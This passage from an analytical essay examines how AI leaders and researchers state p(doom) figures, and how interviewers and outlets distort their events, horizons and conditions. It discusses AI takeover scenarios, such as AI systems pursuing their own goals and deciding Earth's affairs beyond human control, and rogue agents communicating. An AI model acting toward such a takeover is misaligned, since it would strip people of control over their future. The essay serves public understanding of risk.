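Within a few sentences, the event had changed from "something catastrophic" to the death of everyone, but the figure had stayed the same. Someone with a separate belief about each event should give extinction the lower number, unless they think any catastrophe would kill everyone. Hinton was joking about a tiger, though, so it would be harsh to hold this against him. In the same conversation, he said that his 2016 prediction that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years was wrong by about a factor of three, then immediately explained that he did not mean exactly three. He is loose with numbers even when he knows roughly what happened, so a loose figure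 from him may still reflect a belief.

He made his remark about wild guesses and gut feelings on CNN in August 2026, in reply to an anchor who had read out the 10 to 20% figure. He neither repeated nor corrected the figure.

When Hinton appeared on the BBC's *Newsnight* in September, an Anthropic researcher's claim of "over 10%" within ten years had already been widely reported. (凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) credits the claim to Coxon, while Axios credits it to Hubinger.) Hinton said that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate, and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, was surprised that he broadly agreed with the researcher. He also said that he had once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, and later in 10 to 20, but now thought it might come within ten.

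A month later, he told the Guardian that he meant the figure to point to a serious risk. According to 凤凰网, he added that nobody knows how serious it is.

### Pichai and Hassabis

In 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked two of the most senior people in Google's AI work for their p(doom), and neither gave him a number.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Fridman calls p(doom) a "ridiculous concept" and explains it as the probability that AI might destroy all of human civilisation. He says his own is about 10%, then asks Pichai, the chief executive of Google, for his. Mentioning a number before asking a question can pull the answer towards that number, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Pichai answered in words, however, so there is no figure that the 10% could have influenced.

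Pichai replied that if p(doom) were really high, all of humanity would at some point unite to bring it down, so the risk partly regulates itself. This made him optimistic, although he thought the underlying risk was "actually pretty high". He seems to have had two conditional probabilities in mind: the chance of catastrophe if people don't respond to the danger, and the chance if they respond as he expects. Someone could consistently put the first at 50% and the second at 2%, but a listener who heard only one of those numbers would misunderstand that person's view.

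Pichai may have said "pretty high" partly because he heard Fridman's 10% and thought it was a lot. But people might also use the phrase for a 1% or a 40% chance of losing civilisation.

Even Pichai's wording is uncertain. Fridman's website prints the passage twice, once in the conversation and once as a highlight at the top of the page. In the highlight, Pichai says his optimism "doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high", which is odd and nearly reverses the point. The page includes a warning that the transcript may contain errors.

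In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Fridman asked Hassabis for his p(doom) without first mentioning a number. He called it a "ridiculous question" and defined p(doom) this time as the probability that human civilisation destroys itself. That definition doesn't mention AI, but Hassabis answered about AI. He said he had no number because one "would imply a level of precision that is not there", and that he didn't know how other people were getting theirs. In his view, nobody knows what these technologies will be able to do, how fast they will develop or how controllable they will be.

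Hassabis still said that the risk was "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible". The change from "definitely" to "probably" suggests that he believes the first claim more strongly than the second. On Ramsey's account, that could amount to a credence about the size of the risk, even if he has never put a number on it.

Hassabis does use rough numbers elsewhere. About ten minutes earlier he had told Fridman that AI would probably have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. No listener would think he had measured either figure. He may expect people to take a percentage more literally than "ten times". If so, his refusal to give one reflects his view of listeners as much as his own beliefs.

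We can't tell from the two interviews whether hearing Fridman's 10% made any difference, because there was only one guest in each condition and Fridman defined the event differently for each. But a practised guest can easily decline to give a figure. Pichai said that p(doom) comes up now and then in the office kitchens at Google, then spoke for about a minute and a half without giving a number, and Fridman did not press him. So at least some of the people who do give numbers could have avoided it, which counts a little against the idea that interviewers force guests to invent them. It also means that lists of figures contain mostly people who are comfortable giving one.

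### Musk, Leike and Altman

At the Abundance Summit in March 2024, Musk said that he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance was about 10 or 20%. More than a year later, Hinton said that he agreed with Musk. Because each man has cited the other, a reader who counts these as two independent estimates is probably counting one of them twice.

Musk's figure has since stayed within that range. He gave a 20% chance of annihilation on Joe Rogan's podcast in early 2025, and Scribner reports around 20%. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, writes that it has hovered between 10% and 20%. A borrowed number can still express a belief, since Musk would hardly have cited Hinton if he thought the risk was one in a thousand. But Hinton seems to have chosen 10 to 20% rather than 5% or 30%, so Musk's repeating it adds almost no evidence for those values.

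Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later joined Anthropic, has given a range of 10 to 90%. Both of Hinton's numbers from the METR session fall within that range. A follow-up question, such as whether 5% was too low, would have shown whether Leike meant 10% as an actual lower limit.

Shontell interviewed Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, for an hour in September 2026 on topics including the risk AI poses to humanity. Her article gives percentages for Musk and Amodei but none for Altman. She reports that he told her no gamble with humanity was acceptable, and that he would be willing to defy his investors if he had to stop development. Those statements are about which risks people should take, and someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% could make them as sincerely as someone who puts it at 30%. Altman had also told Axios that month that the industry was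 "sailing in unknown waters", which expresses uncertainty but no particular probability.

Directly after giving Hinton's figure of 10 to 20%, CBS News wrote that Pichai, Musk and Altman had all expressed similar worries. Only Musk had put forward a similar figure, so readers may wrongly attribute one to Pichai or Altman.

### The exchanges side by side

| Exchange | Question, and who named a number first | Sign of preparation | Answer and hedge | Basis offered |
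|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, CBS, March 2023 | Open request for a number, with leave to decline; nobody named one | None | 0 to 100%; "not inconceivable" | None |
| Hinton, METR, June 2024 | Question session; Hinton | Already had a public figure and a private one | Over 50%; 10 to 20% after weighing others' views | For the lower figure, other people's opinions |
| Hinton, *Today*, December 2024 | Had he changed his mind about one in ten?; the presenter | Familiar question | "Not really, 10% to 20%" | AI will be more intelligent than people |
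| Hinton, CBS, April 2025 | Chance that AI takes control; Hinton | Familiar question | 10 to 20%; "wild guess" | Agreement with Musk |
| Hinton, *The Diary of a CEO*, June 2025 | Which of two people would he bet on?; Hinton | "I often say" | 10 to 20%; "just gut" | Human ingenuity |
| Hinton, AI for Good, July 2025 | Is 20% in 20 years correct?; Thompson | Thompson cited his earlier comments | "More or less, yes"; gut feelings | None for the number |
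| Hinton, CNN, August 2026 | Anchor read out 10 to 20% | Familiar question | No number of his own; "wild guess" | None |
| Hinton, *Newsnight*, September 2026 | A claim of "over 10%" was in the news | Familiar question | 10% not unreasonable, 1% silly; nobody knows | No experience of technology smarter than people |
| Pichai with Fridman, 2025 | What would your p(doom) be?; Fridman, with 10% | Topic familiar from work | No number; optimistic, underlying risk "pretty high" | People will unite against a clear threat |
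| Hassabis with Fridman, 2025 | "Ridiculous question"; nobody named one | Had a reason for declining | No number; "non-zero", "probably non-negligible" | Unknown capability, speed and controllability |

Hinton's hedges are almost all about the basis for the figures. He says that there is no good way to estimate the probability and that nobody knows, but he never says in these exchanges that he doesn't believe the figure. He hedges both when he names the number and when the interviewer does, so he isn't just distancing himself from other people's words.

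The reasons he gives change much more than the number does. He has justified 10 to 20% by citing his colleagues' opinions, Musk's agreement and human ingenuity. People often have several reasons for one belief, but if the number came from these reasons, it should sometimes have changed when they did.

When someone else names a figure, Hinton tends to accept it or stay close to it. He accepted 20% from Thompson and thought 10% reasonable on *Newsnight*, and when the *Today* presenter mentioned one in ten, he widened it to 10 to 20%. All these figures fall within the range he had given at METR. We would expect the same answers whether he has a rough belief somewhere in that region or remembers his usual range and checks each number against it. An interviewer who suggested a figure outside the range, such as 35%, might have learned more. The closest anyone came to doing so was suggesting 1%,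 which he called silly.

### A stable belief or a rehearsed line

If Hinton has given nearly the same figure since 2023, he might hold a stable belief, have learned a line, or both. A surgeon who tells every patient that an operation fails one time in ten has rehearsed the sentence and also believes it. Hinton used his tiger cub analogy on CBS in April 2025 and again at AI for Good in July, and repeating it doesn't suggest that he isn't worried.

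Repetition makes each new interview less informative. Once a person has said "10 to 20%" in public, he can repeat it from memory in the next interview without thinking about AI at all. Ten interviews with the same answer are little better than one as evidence of what he would say if he thought the matter through again. The useful interviews are those where the question or the world had changed in a way that gave him a reason to revise his figure.

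One such change is in the period the figure covers. In December 2024 Hinton's 10 to 20% covered the next three decades. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 3.5 to 7% for any one of those decades. By September 2026 he found 10% reasonable for a single decade, which is a clear increase and fits his remark that the danger had come closer. But he would also have said 10% if he were repeating a familiar number regardless of the period. A third possibility is that his figure is for AI eventually taking over, and the period only reflects when he expects machines to become smarter than people. In that case he could have changed his mind about the timing but not about the danger.

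An interviewer could test this by asking for figures for ten years and thirty years in the same conversation. Someone reporting a belief should give a lower figure for ten years, or explain why nearly all the risk falls in the first decade. No one asked for both figures in any of the exchanges in the table.

The evidence has changed as well. Hinton told the Guardian in October 2026 that a few years ago people had dismissed as science fiction the idea of rogue AI agents learning to talk to each other, and, as Constantin reports, he added, "And it's all happened." He evidently thinks this matters, yet his figure hasn't changed since 2024. News that a person already expected should hardly move him, so an unchanged figure needn't mean that he failed to respond to the evidence. Suppose he had a credence of 15% in catastrophe, and thought such agents were 90% likely to appear if a catastrophe was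 coming and 80% likely if it wasn't. When they appeared, his credence should have risen only to about 16.6%, and he would still have said "10 to 20%".

Hinton seems to hold a real but rough belief, and to have put a number on it in 2023 or 2024 that he has mostly recited since. He has rejected values near 0 and near 100% several times, in different words, which would be hard to explain if he had no belief behind the figure. But people say "I often say" to introduce a line they know by heart, and he has never given reasons for 10 to 20% in particular. The METR session may be the best guide to what he thinks, because there he explained how his usual answer differed from his own opinion. If his view hasn't changed since then, he is much more worried than his public figure suggests, though this rests on one remark from more than two years ago.

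Musk's number probably came from Hinton. Pichai and Hassabis have opinions about the risk but gave no figure for it.

Transcripts also rarely show whether a host sent the questions in advance or what an editor cut. The AI for Good transcript attributes several of Thompson's questions to Hinton, so readers have to infer who said what. Hinton's *Newsnight* remarks reached Chinese readers through Business Insider's report and then a translation, and a phrase such as "not unreasonable" can easily become stronger or weaker in the process.

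A transcript contains only the answer to the question the interviewer asked. Nobody knows what Hinton would have said in July 2025 if Thompson had read out 5% or 40%, or what Pichai would have said if Fridman had not given his own number. Researchers can measure the effect of such differences by asking large groups of people different versions of a question, but that wouldn't show how much they affected the answer from Hinton, who had been answering this question for two years.

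## Which event, by when and on what condition

Even an exact transcript may not show what a figure is the probability of. A credence has to be about some claim, and for an AI catastrophe that claim has an outcome, a time horizon and often a condition, such as that someone builds superintelligence. Hinton's 20% at AI for Good covered both "something catastrophic" and, in a joke, the death of everyone. Serious lists of p(doom) figures also mix events that differ just as much.

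### What p(doom) can refer to

Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, listed four meanings of the term and wrote that there were about ten more. One of the four assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, and another assumes superintelligence.

| Meaning | Outcome | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills us soon | Death | 5 to 10 years | None |
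| AI kills us eventually | Death | 80 to 200 years | None |
| We die after AGI | Death | Shortly after AGI | Someone builds AGI |
| We die after superintelligence | Death | Shortly after superintelligence | Someone builds superintelligence |
| Lex Fridman's use, according to King | Death | Ever | None |
| A looser use that King has noticed | Catastrophe from any source, including nuclear war and climate change | Not given | Not given |

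Nearly all of these meanings have the same outcome, but people also disagree about what that outcome is. One of King's readers illustrated the problem with an imaginary conversation. Alice's p(doom) is 90%, because she thinks AI will very probably take control away from humanity, though she doesn't especially expect it to kill everyone. Bob also thinks humanity will very probably lose control, but he counts only extinction as doom and says 5%. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob is hardly worried about losing control. In *Taboo P(doom)*, another discussion on the forum, two people by contrast have the same p(doom), but one has in mind an AI that takes people apart for their atoms and the other a slow loss of power in which nobody dies and everyone may live well.

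How much the horizon matters depends on how the speaker expects the technology to develop. Someone may think that today's language models will never become AGI but that real AGI, when it comes, will be hard to control. As a commenter points out in *There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)"*, a discussion of King's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, such a person could give a high figure for 2100 and a low one for 2030. Someone who expects AI to seize power almost as soon as it can would place nearly all the risk in the first few years after AGI, so a longer horizon would add little to their figure.

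In 2024 Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave a p(doom) of 50% for an "undefined time period". If the risk stayed at even 1% a year, the chance of doom would be 63% within a century and 99% within five centuries. A person who gives 50% with no time limit must therefore expect the danger to pass at some point, although listeners may not realise it.

Mostaque's figure appears on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website beside answers to different questions. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said "like 20 percent or something" when an interviewer asked how likely she herself was to die from AI before 2100. That includes an attack that kills her but spares most people, and excludes an extinction after she has died of something else. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, answered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" when asked about the chance of human extinction within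 a year after something like human-level AI arrives.

A figure may also depend on what people do about the danger. The same website's editors would rather have several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society. Their reason is that one person may give a high number because he thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because she thinks it could but won't.

### Amodei's 10 to 25%

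Dario Amodei gave figures in at least three interviews between 2023 and 2025. In July 2023 an interviewer asked whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist. Fortune (2023) reported that he guessed things would go really well, but saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that "this will go wrong".

That October, on a technology podcast called The Logan Bartlett Show, he was more specific. He gave 10 to 25% to something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in The Blaze's *Google invests $2 billion in AI company*. IBTimes UK quotes him as saying the cause could be a failure of the model itself, misuse by people, organisations or states, or conflict that AI provokes among them. His estimate therefore seems to cover a ruinous war that AI helped start and most of humanity survived. He set no time limit.

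The Blaze's headline nonetheless said that Amodei admitted a "one in four chance of destroying humanity". IBTimes UK reported that he thought the chance of AI "destroying the world" could be as high as 25%. It put that phrase in quotation marks, though it appears in none of the longer remarks the article quotes. Amodei had described a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, which The Blaze changed to the end of humanity and IBTimes UK to the end of the world. Both led with the top of his range, though The Blaze gave the whole range further down. The podcast's producers listed "Will AI destroy humanity?" and "Probability of AI Catastrophe" as separate chapters, nearly forty minutes apart, on the episode page for The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023).

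In September 2025 Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asked Amodei on stage for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Axios's report, *Amodei on AI*, defines p(doom) as the probability that AI goes wrong and "specifically that it destroys humanity", but doesn't quote Amodei agreeing to that definition or naming any harm he had in mind.

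One outlet connected Amodei's 25% with extinction, but two others supplied different events. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* calls the event a "society-ending disaster". It says he meant several things, including badly misused AI and existential risks, but doesn't quote him on any of them. The headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* attaches the figure to job losses and security risks, although the article later calls it the chance of "AI dooming us all".

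*Washington's next big debate* (Axios, 2025) reports that Amodei repeated his prediction of a possible white-collar "bloodbath" in that interview and said the outcome wasn't certain. According to Windows Central, he said up to half of white-collar jobs might vanish within one to five years, and he proposed help with adapting to AI and a tax on AI companies. He seems to have regarded job losses as a serious problem that governments could deal with. If he had counted them as things going "really, really badly", 25% would be surprisingly low for someone who kept warning about them. So job losses alone probably didn't count, but a social collapse that followed from them might have.

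We can't tell from these remarks whether Amodei became more worried between 2023 and 2025. If both figures are for the same event, he moved from a range to the top of that range. But "really, really badly" may cover more than a civilisation-scale catastrophe, in which case he could have given a higher figure without being more worried. Axios hid the change by reporting in 2025 that he had given 25% in the past. A year later, it cited the 25% as evidence that influential people had been echoing Hubinger's position for years. But Hubinger had written about all humans dying within a decade, and Amodei's sentence mentions neither deaths nor a date.

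Amodei does not always give a probability. In a 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, he wrote that nothing in it was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

### Hubinger's decade and Coxon's

Hubinger's post of September 2026 is much more definite. Maxwell (2026) reproduces it in full in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. Hubinger wrote that people at Anthropic really do believe AI could kill all humans, then added: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The outcome is very clear, and the horizon is most naturally read as ten years from the day of the post, so September 2036. He stated no condition, which suggests the figure already allows for whatever Anthropic and everyone else will do about the danger.

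The figure is a lower bound. Someone who thinks the chance is 11% and someone who thinks it is 60% could both write ">10%". Maxwell's headline changes it to a 10% chance, while Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* keeps both the bound and the decade.

Maxwell also wrote in her opening sentence that there was a 10% chance AI could kill all humans "in the future — without proper safeguards". This leaves out the time horizon and adds a condition Hubinger hadn't stated. Suppose Hubinger gives proper safeguards a 50% chance, and thinks the risk would be 2% with them and 18% without them. His overall figure is then 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 18% = 10%. If the 10% were instead his figure for a world without safeguards, with the rest unchanged, his overall figure would be 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%. Maxwell's version therefore makes him sound less worried than he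 is.

Shendruk's "by 2030" may have come from the post Hubinger was answering. Coxon had written that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", with no percentage. Hubinger began his reply with "Jacob is correct here", repeated the words about earnest belief, and then gave his own number for a longer period. A reader who remembers both posts can easily attach the 10% to Coxon's date. (The Chinese report that credited the 10% to Coxon made a similar mistake about the speaker.)

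If the yearly risk *r* is constant, Shendruk's version more than doubles the risk up to the end of 2030. A 10% chance over ten years means that (1 − *r*)^10 = 0.9, so *r* is about 1.05%. The end of 2030 is about 4.3 years after the date of the post, and the risk over that time is 1 − 0.9^0.43, or about 4.4%, compared with 10% in Shendruk's version. If Hubinger had meant 10% by the end of 2030, the same yearly risk would give 1 − 0.9^(10/4.3), or about 22%, over the full ten years.

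Hubinger probably doesn't think the risk is constant, since Maxwell reports that he considers today's models low-risk and worries about more capable ones. If the yearly risk starts at zero and rises steadily, for a total of 10% over the decade, only about 2 percentage points fall before the end of 2030. But if he expects superintelligence in 2028 and thinks the outcome will be clear soon afterwards, his figure for 2030 could be nearly as high as his figure for 2036. Shendruk's date might then be close to Hubinger's opinion, but readers couldn't tell that from his post.

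Shendruk also defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and, under that definition, lists Amodei at 10 to 25% and Musk at 10 to 30%. She reasonably complains that the values vary widely, but some of that variation comes from putting answers about different events in one column.

### Christiano's separate figures

Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026, has given more figures than almost anyone. Reporters have often left out the event, deadline or condition that makes a figure definite.

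On a podcast in 2023, Christiano described a gradual acceleration of AI and said that overall the chance might be "50/50" of "doom shortly after you have AI systems that are human level". He also put the chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead at 10 to 20%. *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023) uses the second figure in its headline. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* uses the first, and its headline gives a 50% chance without mentioning that the figure applies to the period after human-level AI arrives. Someone who saw only the headlines might think Christiano had changed his mind or one of the reporters had misheard him.

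Christiano (2023) had already tried to prevent this in *I’m often asked*, which he says he wrote because people were misinterpreting numbers he had quoted on a podcast. He distinguished dying from having a bad future, and dying because of AI from dying of something else while AI is changing the world very fast. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems govern the world without sharing our values or caring much about helping us, which people might survive. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

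| Outcome | Probability | How it adds up |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build, 7% by smarter systems that AI builds later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths without a takeover, 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

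Christiano's "50/50" on the podcast is evidently close to his 46%, which covers far more than death. The table also implies that only about half of the AI takeovers he imagined would kill most people (11% out of 22%). Even specialists had misunderstood him. One commenter, who put the chance of messing up the future at 80 to 90%, had thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%.

When readers asked about conditions, Christiano replied that the figures were all-things-considered estimates, which took into account that people will do their best to prevent the risk. If people made no effort to avoid a takeover, he would raise the 15% to about 50%, and if they continued to make none indefinitely, he would raise it to perhaps 80 or 90%. He doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent assumption, because much depends on what counts as effort, and voluntary measures are hard to tell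 apart from government regulation.

Few publicly stated percentages refer to events as clearly defined as Christiano's, but by his own account the values are rough. He wrote that readers should treat them as having "0.5 significant figures", and that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% on another, usually without new evidence. An odd value such as 46% is only the result of adding other estimates together. He recommended that nobody defer even to the 15%, the one number connected with his job. When another researcher commented that their similar numbers mostly showed how uninformative such credences are, Christiano agreed that his added little to the basic view that a takeover is a real possibility and not an exotic one.

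In November 2026 Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the opening, in which he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with a person no more able to stop them than to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

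He called a takeover "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He gave "maybe 20 percent" to the broader possibility that, within a year, AI with the wrong aims would prevent listeners from living normally because they were dead, enslaved or suffering from collateral damage.

Both quotations appear in Wilkins's *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (2026), but Wilkins opens the article by writing that a coin toss may be the best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so". This drops the condition, shortens three years to one, and presents a figure for the fastest and most careless development as the best case. The sentence with the coin flip contains no date, so Wilkins may have taken one from the 20% estimate that follows. Wells and EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026)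 both connect the coin flip to the three years and keep the condition. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) keeps the condition but leaves out the three years and refers to things ending "disastrously" instead of a takeover.

Wells goes further than the lecture he quotes when he writes in a subheading that AI will "probably" kill most of us. Christiano said that an AI accident was the most likely reason most people in the room would die. But a cause can be the most likely at 25% if every other cause is below that, so his remark doesn't imply that death by AI is probable.

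Christiano gave a third figure on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast the following week, when he said the risk of a takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is a fair summary but sounds more exact than his statement. Measured by ratio, any value above about 3% is closer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano added that the risk would be "significantly more than" 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions.

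These figures are consistent. The 20% covers a broader event than the 10%, so it should be higher. A coin flip over three years of racing corresponds to a constant risk of about 21% a year (0.79³ is roughly 0.5), which is well above the 10%. Christiano expects much of the risk to come later in the three years, so his first-year figure for a race would be somewhat lower. He had also become more worried since 2023. One reason he gave, according to Constantin, was the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

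Christiano kept the events, periods and conditions distinct over several days and with two audiences, which is hard to do without an opinion about each, although someone making up numbers on stage could get some of these relations right by luck or by remembering to give broader events higher numbers. People who read only the headlines could not have seen these distinctions.

### Bengio and Irving on a common condition

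Irving's 50% assumes that someone builds superintelligence, so his overall figure also depends on how likely he thinks that is. If the risk without superintelligence is negligible, his overall figure is 10% if he gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving, 25% if he gives it a 50% chance, and 40% if he gives it an 80% chance. Quoting his 50% without the condition would imply he is almost certain that someone will build superintelligence.

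If Hubinger gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and thinks all the danger comes from it, his "over 10%" means a risk of over 20% once it exists. Because "over 10%" is only a lower bound, he could also agree with Irving completely.

Bengio's 2023 estimate already had both parts, with human-level AI instead of superintelligence. He gave an even chance that it would arrive within a decade, and a better-than-even chance that the AI, or people using it, would then attack humanity at scale. Multiplied, these come to more than 25%, but his estimate was about 20%. He may have rounded down, or he may have allowed for the chance that such an attack would fail. If the second chance is taken as 50% and four in five attacks ended in catastrophe, the result would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20%.

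On that reading, Bengio put the risk at 40% if human-level AI arrived, and Irving puts it at 50% if superintelligence does. Listing them as "Bengio 20%, Irving 50%" therefore exaggerates their disagreement. Their conditions still differ, since superintelligence is far more capable than human-level AI and presumably more dangerous. Bengio's time horizon is also unclear, because the decade applies to the technology's arrival and he didn't say whether the catastrophe had to happen within it too.

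Christiano's figures can be put in the same form. He told Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down, and Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, describes this as superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. If a takeover within the year requires such a system, a 10% chance of takeover implies a risk of at least 30% once the system exists, because 10% is 30% of one third. That is lower than Irving's figure, but it covers only the part of the year that remains after the system appears. Patel's title says we are twelve months away from AIs that *can* overthrow the government, which is a claim about what AI might be able to do, but a hurried reader could take it for a forecast of what AI will do.

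### A bad winter

People often have credences about events they couldn't define. The householder with the old boiler may give a bad winter a 30% chance without having decided how many nights of frost make a winter bad. If that is acceptable, it might seem just as acceptable for a speaker to give "doom" a 20% chance without defining it.

The comparison works as long as the unclear cases are unlikely. Suppose the householder gives 25% to a winter that all her neighbours would call bad, 10% to a borderline one and 65% to a mild one. Wherever anyone draws the line, her probability of a bad winter is between 25% and 35%, so "about 30%" summarises her view well.

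In 2023, Christiano gave 20% to the death of most humans, which everybody would call doom. The other 26 points of his 46% total cover takeovers that leave most people alive, permanent dystopias and other failures, and people disagree about whether those count. His p(doom) could be anything from 20% to 46%, depending on which of them are included, without any change in his opinions. A listener who heard him answer only "30%" in an interview would have learned little about which of these futures he feared.

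The definition hardly matters for someone like Yudkowsky, who is sure that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, because he gives little probability to anything between extinction and safety. But the same vague word can make a figure useless if the person giving it puts substantial probability on those intermediate outcomes.

Neighbours also learn what a bad winter is from winters they have lived through together, but nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. After hearing Amodei, one outlet took him to mean extinction and another job losses. His 25% and 75% also leave no room for a middling outcome, as if the householder had given 25% to a terrible winter and 75% to a glorious one. Amodei had done the same in 2023, when he gave the remaining 75 to 90% to "everything goes fine". He probably divided the future into two rough categories with no exact boundary in mind, though he may believe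 that AI will bring either disaster or triumph. Even without an exact boundary, he could hold a rough credence. His answers over two years were 10 to 20%, 10 to 25% and 25%, all for something very bad, and a person with no opinion would have had little reason to stay in that range.

An interviewer can find out how much a figure depends on the definition by asking for two numbers, one for the death of most people and one for a takeover that most people survive. Christiano's 2023 figures imply answers of 20% and 11%.

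## Figures as signals, small talk and shorthand

Asking for two numbers helps only if the speaker is trying to estimate something. Some people who share these figures, and some observers, say the numbers mostly serve other purposes, such as starting a conversation, showing group membership or giving a warning.

Kevin Roose, a technology reporter, wrote an early account of p(doom) as small talk for the New York Times in December 2023. He reported that people in Silicon Valley were asking each other for their p(doom) as an icebreaker, and that having an answer showed that a person belonged among those who had thought seriously about the dangers of AI. Shendruk recalls that the newspaper called p(doom) a "morbid new statistic".

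In *The doom scale*, Levin, who works at an AI start-up, recalls a house party in San Francisco where someone asked for her p(doom) as casually as if they were remarking on the weather. One guest gave 35 and said another's was around 60. Levin wondered whether "the end" meant the end of humanity, mass unemployment or an economic crisis. She saw no way to avoid answering, and settled on "maybe twenty" because she is an optimist by nature.

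We would expect a made-up answer to arise this way. Levin had not decided what event she was estimating, she felt she had to say something, and the reason she gave was her own temperament, not anything about AI. She adds that everyone there understood that a person's number "doesn't really say much". But temperament can also shape a real belief, and an optimist who says 20 percent evidently doesn't think the danger is negligible. The other guests were also careless when quoting other people's estimates. One of them put Amodei's at 10 to 50 percent, though the range he gave in 2023 went up to only 25.

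### Yudkowsky's complaint

*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a post on LessWrong, reproduces a thread in which Yudkowsky says he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up "AI timelines" at parties. He says that just as they seemed to be listening, they began trading p(doom). He thinks the two numbers serve the same psychological role, and he compares p(doom) to an astrological sign.

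He also objects that the number leaves out how the chance of doom depends on what people do about it, and that two people who give the same figure may expect AI to develop in very different ways. Most people have had no training in calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. He avoids turning his own intuitions into a percentage because they are only "pretty rough log-odds".

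A single percentage doesn't show how vague the speaker's estimate is. Suppose her sense of the odds could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. If her central value is 10%, the odds run from 1 to 27 up to 1 to 3, which is a range of about 4% to 25%. If her central value is 50%, the same factor gives a range of 25% to 75%.

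Yudkowsky objects to people asking for the probability of an AI takeover, though he has a very firm opinion about the danger. One commenter calls him overconfident on this topic and can't see why he objects. Yudkowsky accepts that the answers to the underlying factual questions should "at the very end" add up to a guess, but he objects to people starting with the guess and treating it as part of their identity, which they can do whether or not they believe it.

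The post also quotes Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, who refused to give an interviewer a number. He seems to have one, since he said he was "not particularly confident in my answer". He also said that asking for off-the-cuff figures makes them seem more important than they are.

### Hunches, prophecies and shorthand

Harford compares p(doom) with other kinds of forecast. Some, such as a prediction that Arsenal will win the Champions League, are mostly a way to start a conversation, and he calls these "cognitive snack food". Others attract attention or build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, tried to apply Newton's ideas to the economy without much success, but did well by advertising the forecasts that came true.

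Harford also tells of an astrologer at the court of Louis XI of France, whose prediction of a lady's death was so accurate that the king decided to execute him. When Louis asked him to predict his own death, the astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king. The astrologer chose that forecast entirely for its effect on the king. Babson may have believed every forecast he advertised. Harford doesn't claim that AI researchers are like either man. He accepts that some predictions are real attempts to help people decide, but doubts that the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) figures is a good way to begin a serious discussion.

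Other critics were harsher in September 2026. Shendruk called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and wrote that it rested on the speaker's reputation rather than data. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill had been making a similar complaint for years. In the conference talk *Intelligence is not Enough*, Cantrill (2023) asked where Roose's p(doom) of 5% came from. After Coxon's post, he wrote that experts should be most careful when they raise an alarm, because the public trusts them (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

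A hunch is still a belief, even if little supports it. Gold, who thinks researchers should warn people without using numbers, describes the figures as "subjective credences built mostly from priors and judgment". He therefore agrees with the people he is criticising that the numbers express beliefs.

Even if 10% is only lab shorthand for great uncertainty, as Axios suggests, outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a 10% chance of catastrophe before take-off. The shorthand also conveys more than uncertainty. A researcher who meant only that could say "nobody knows", but by choosing 10% she implies that she doesn't think the risk is one in a million.

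### What the number is good for

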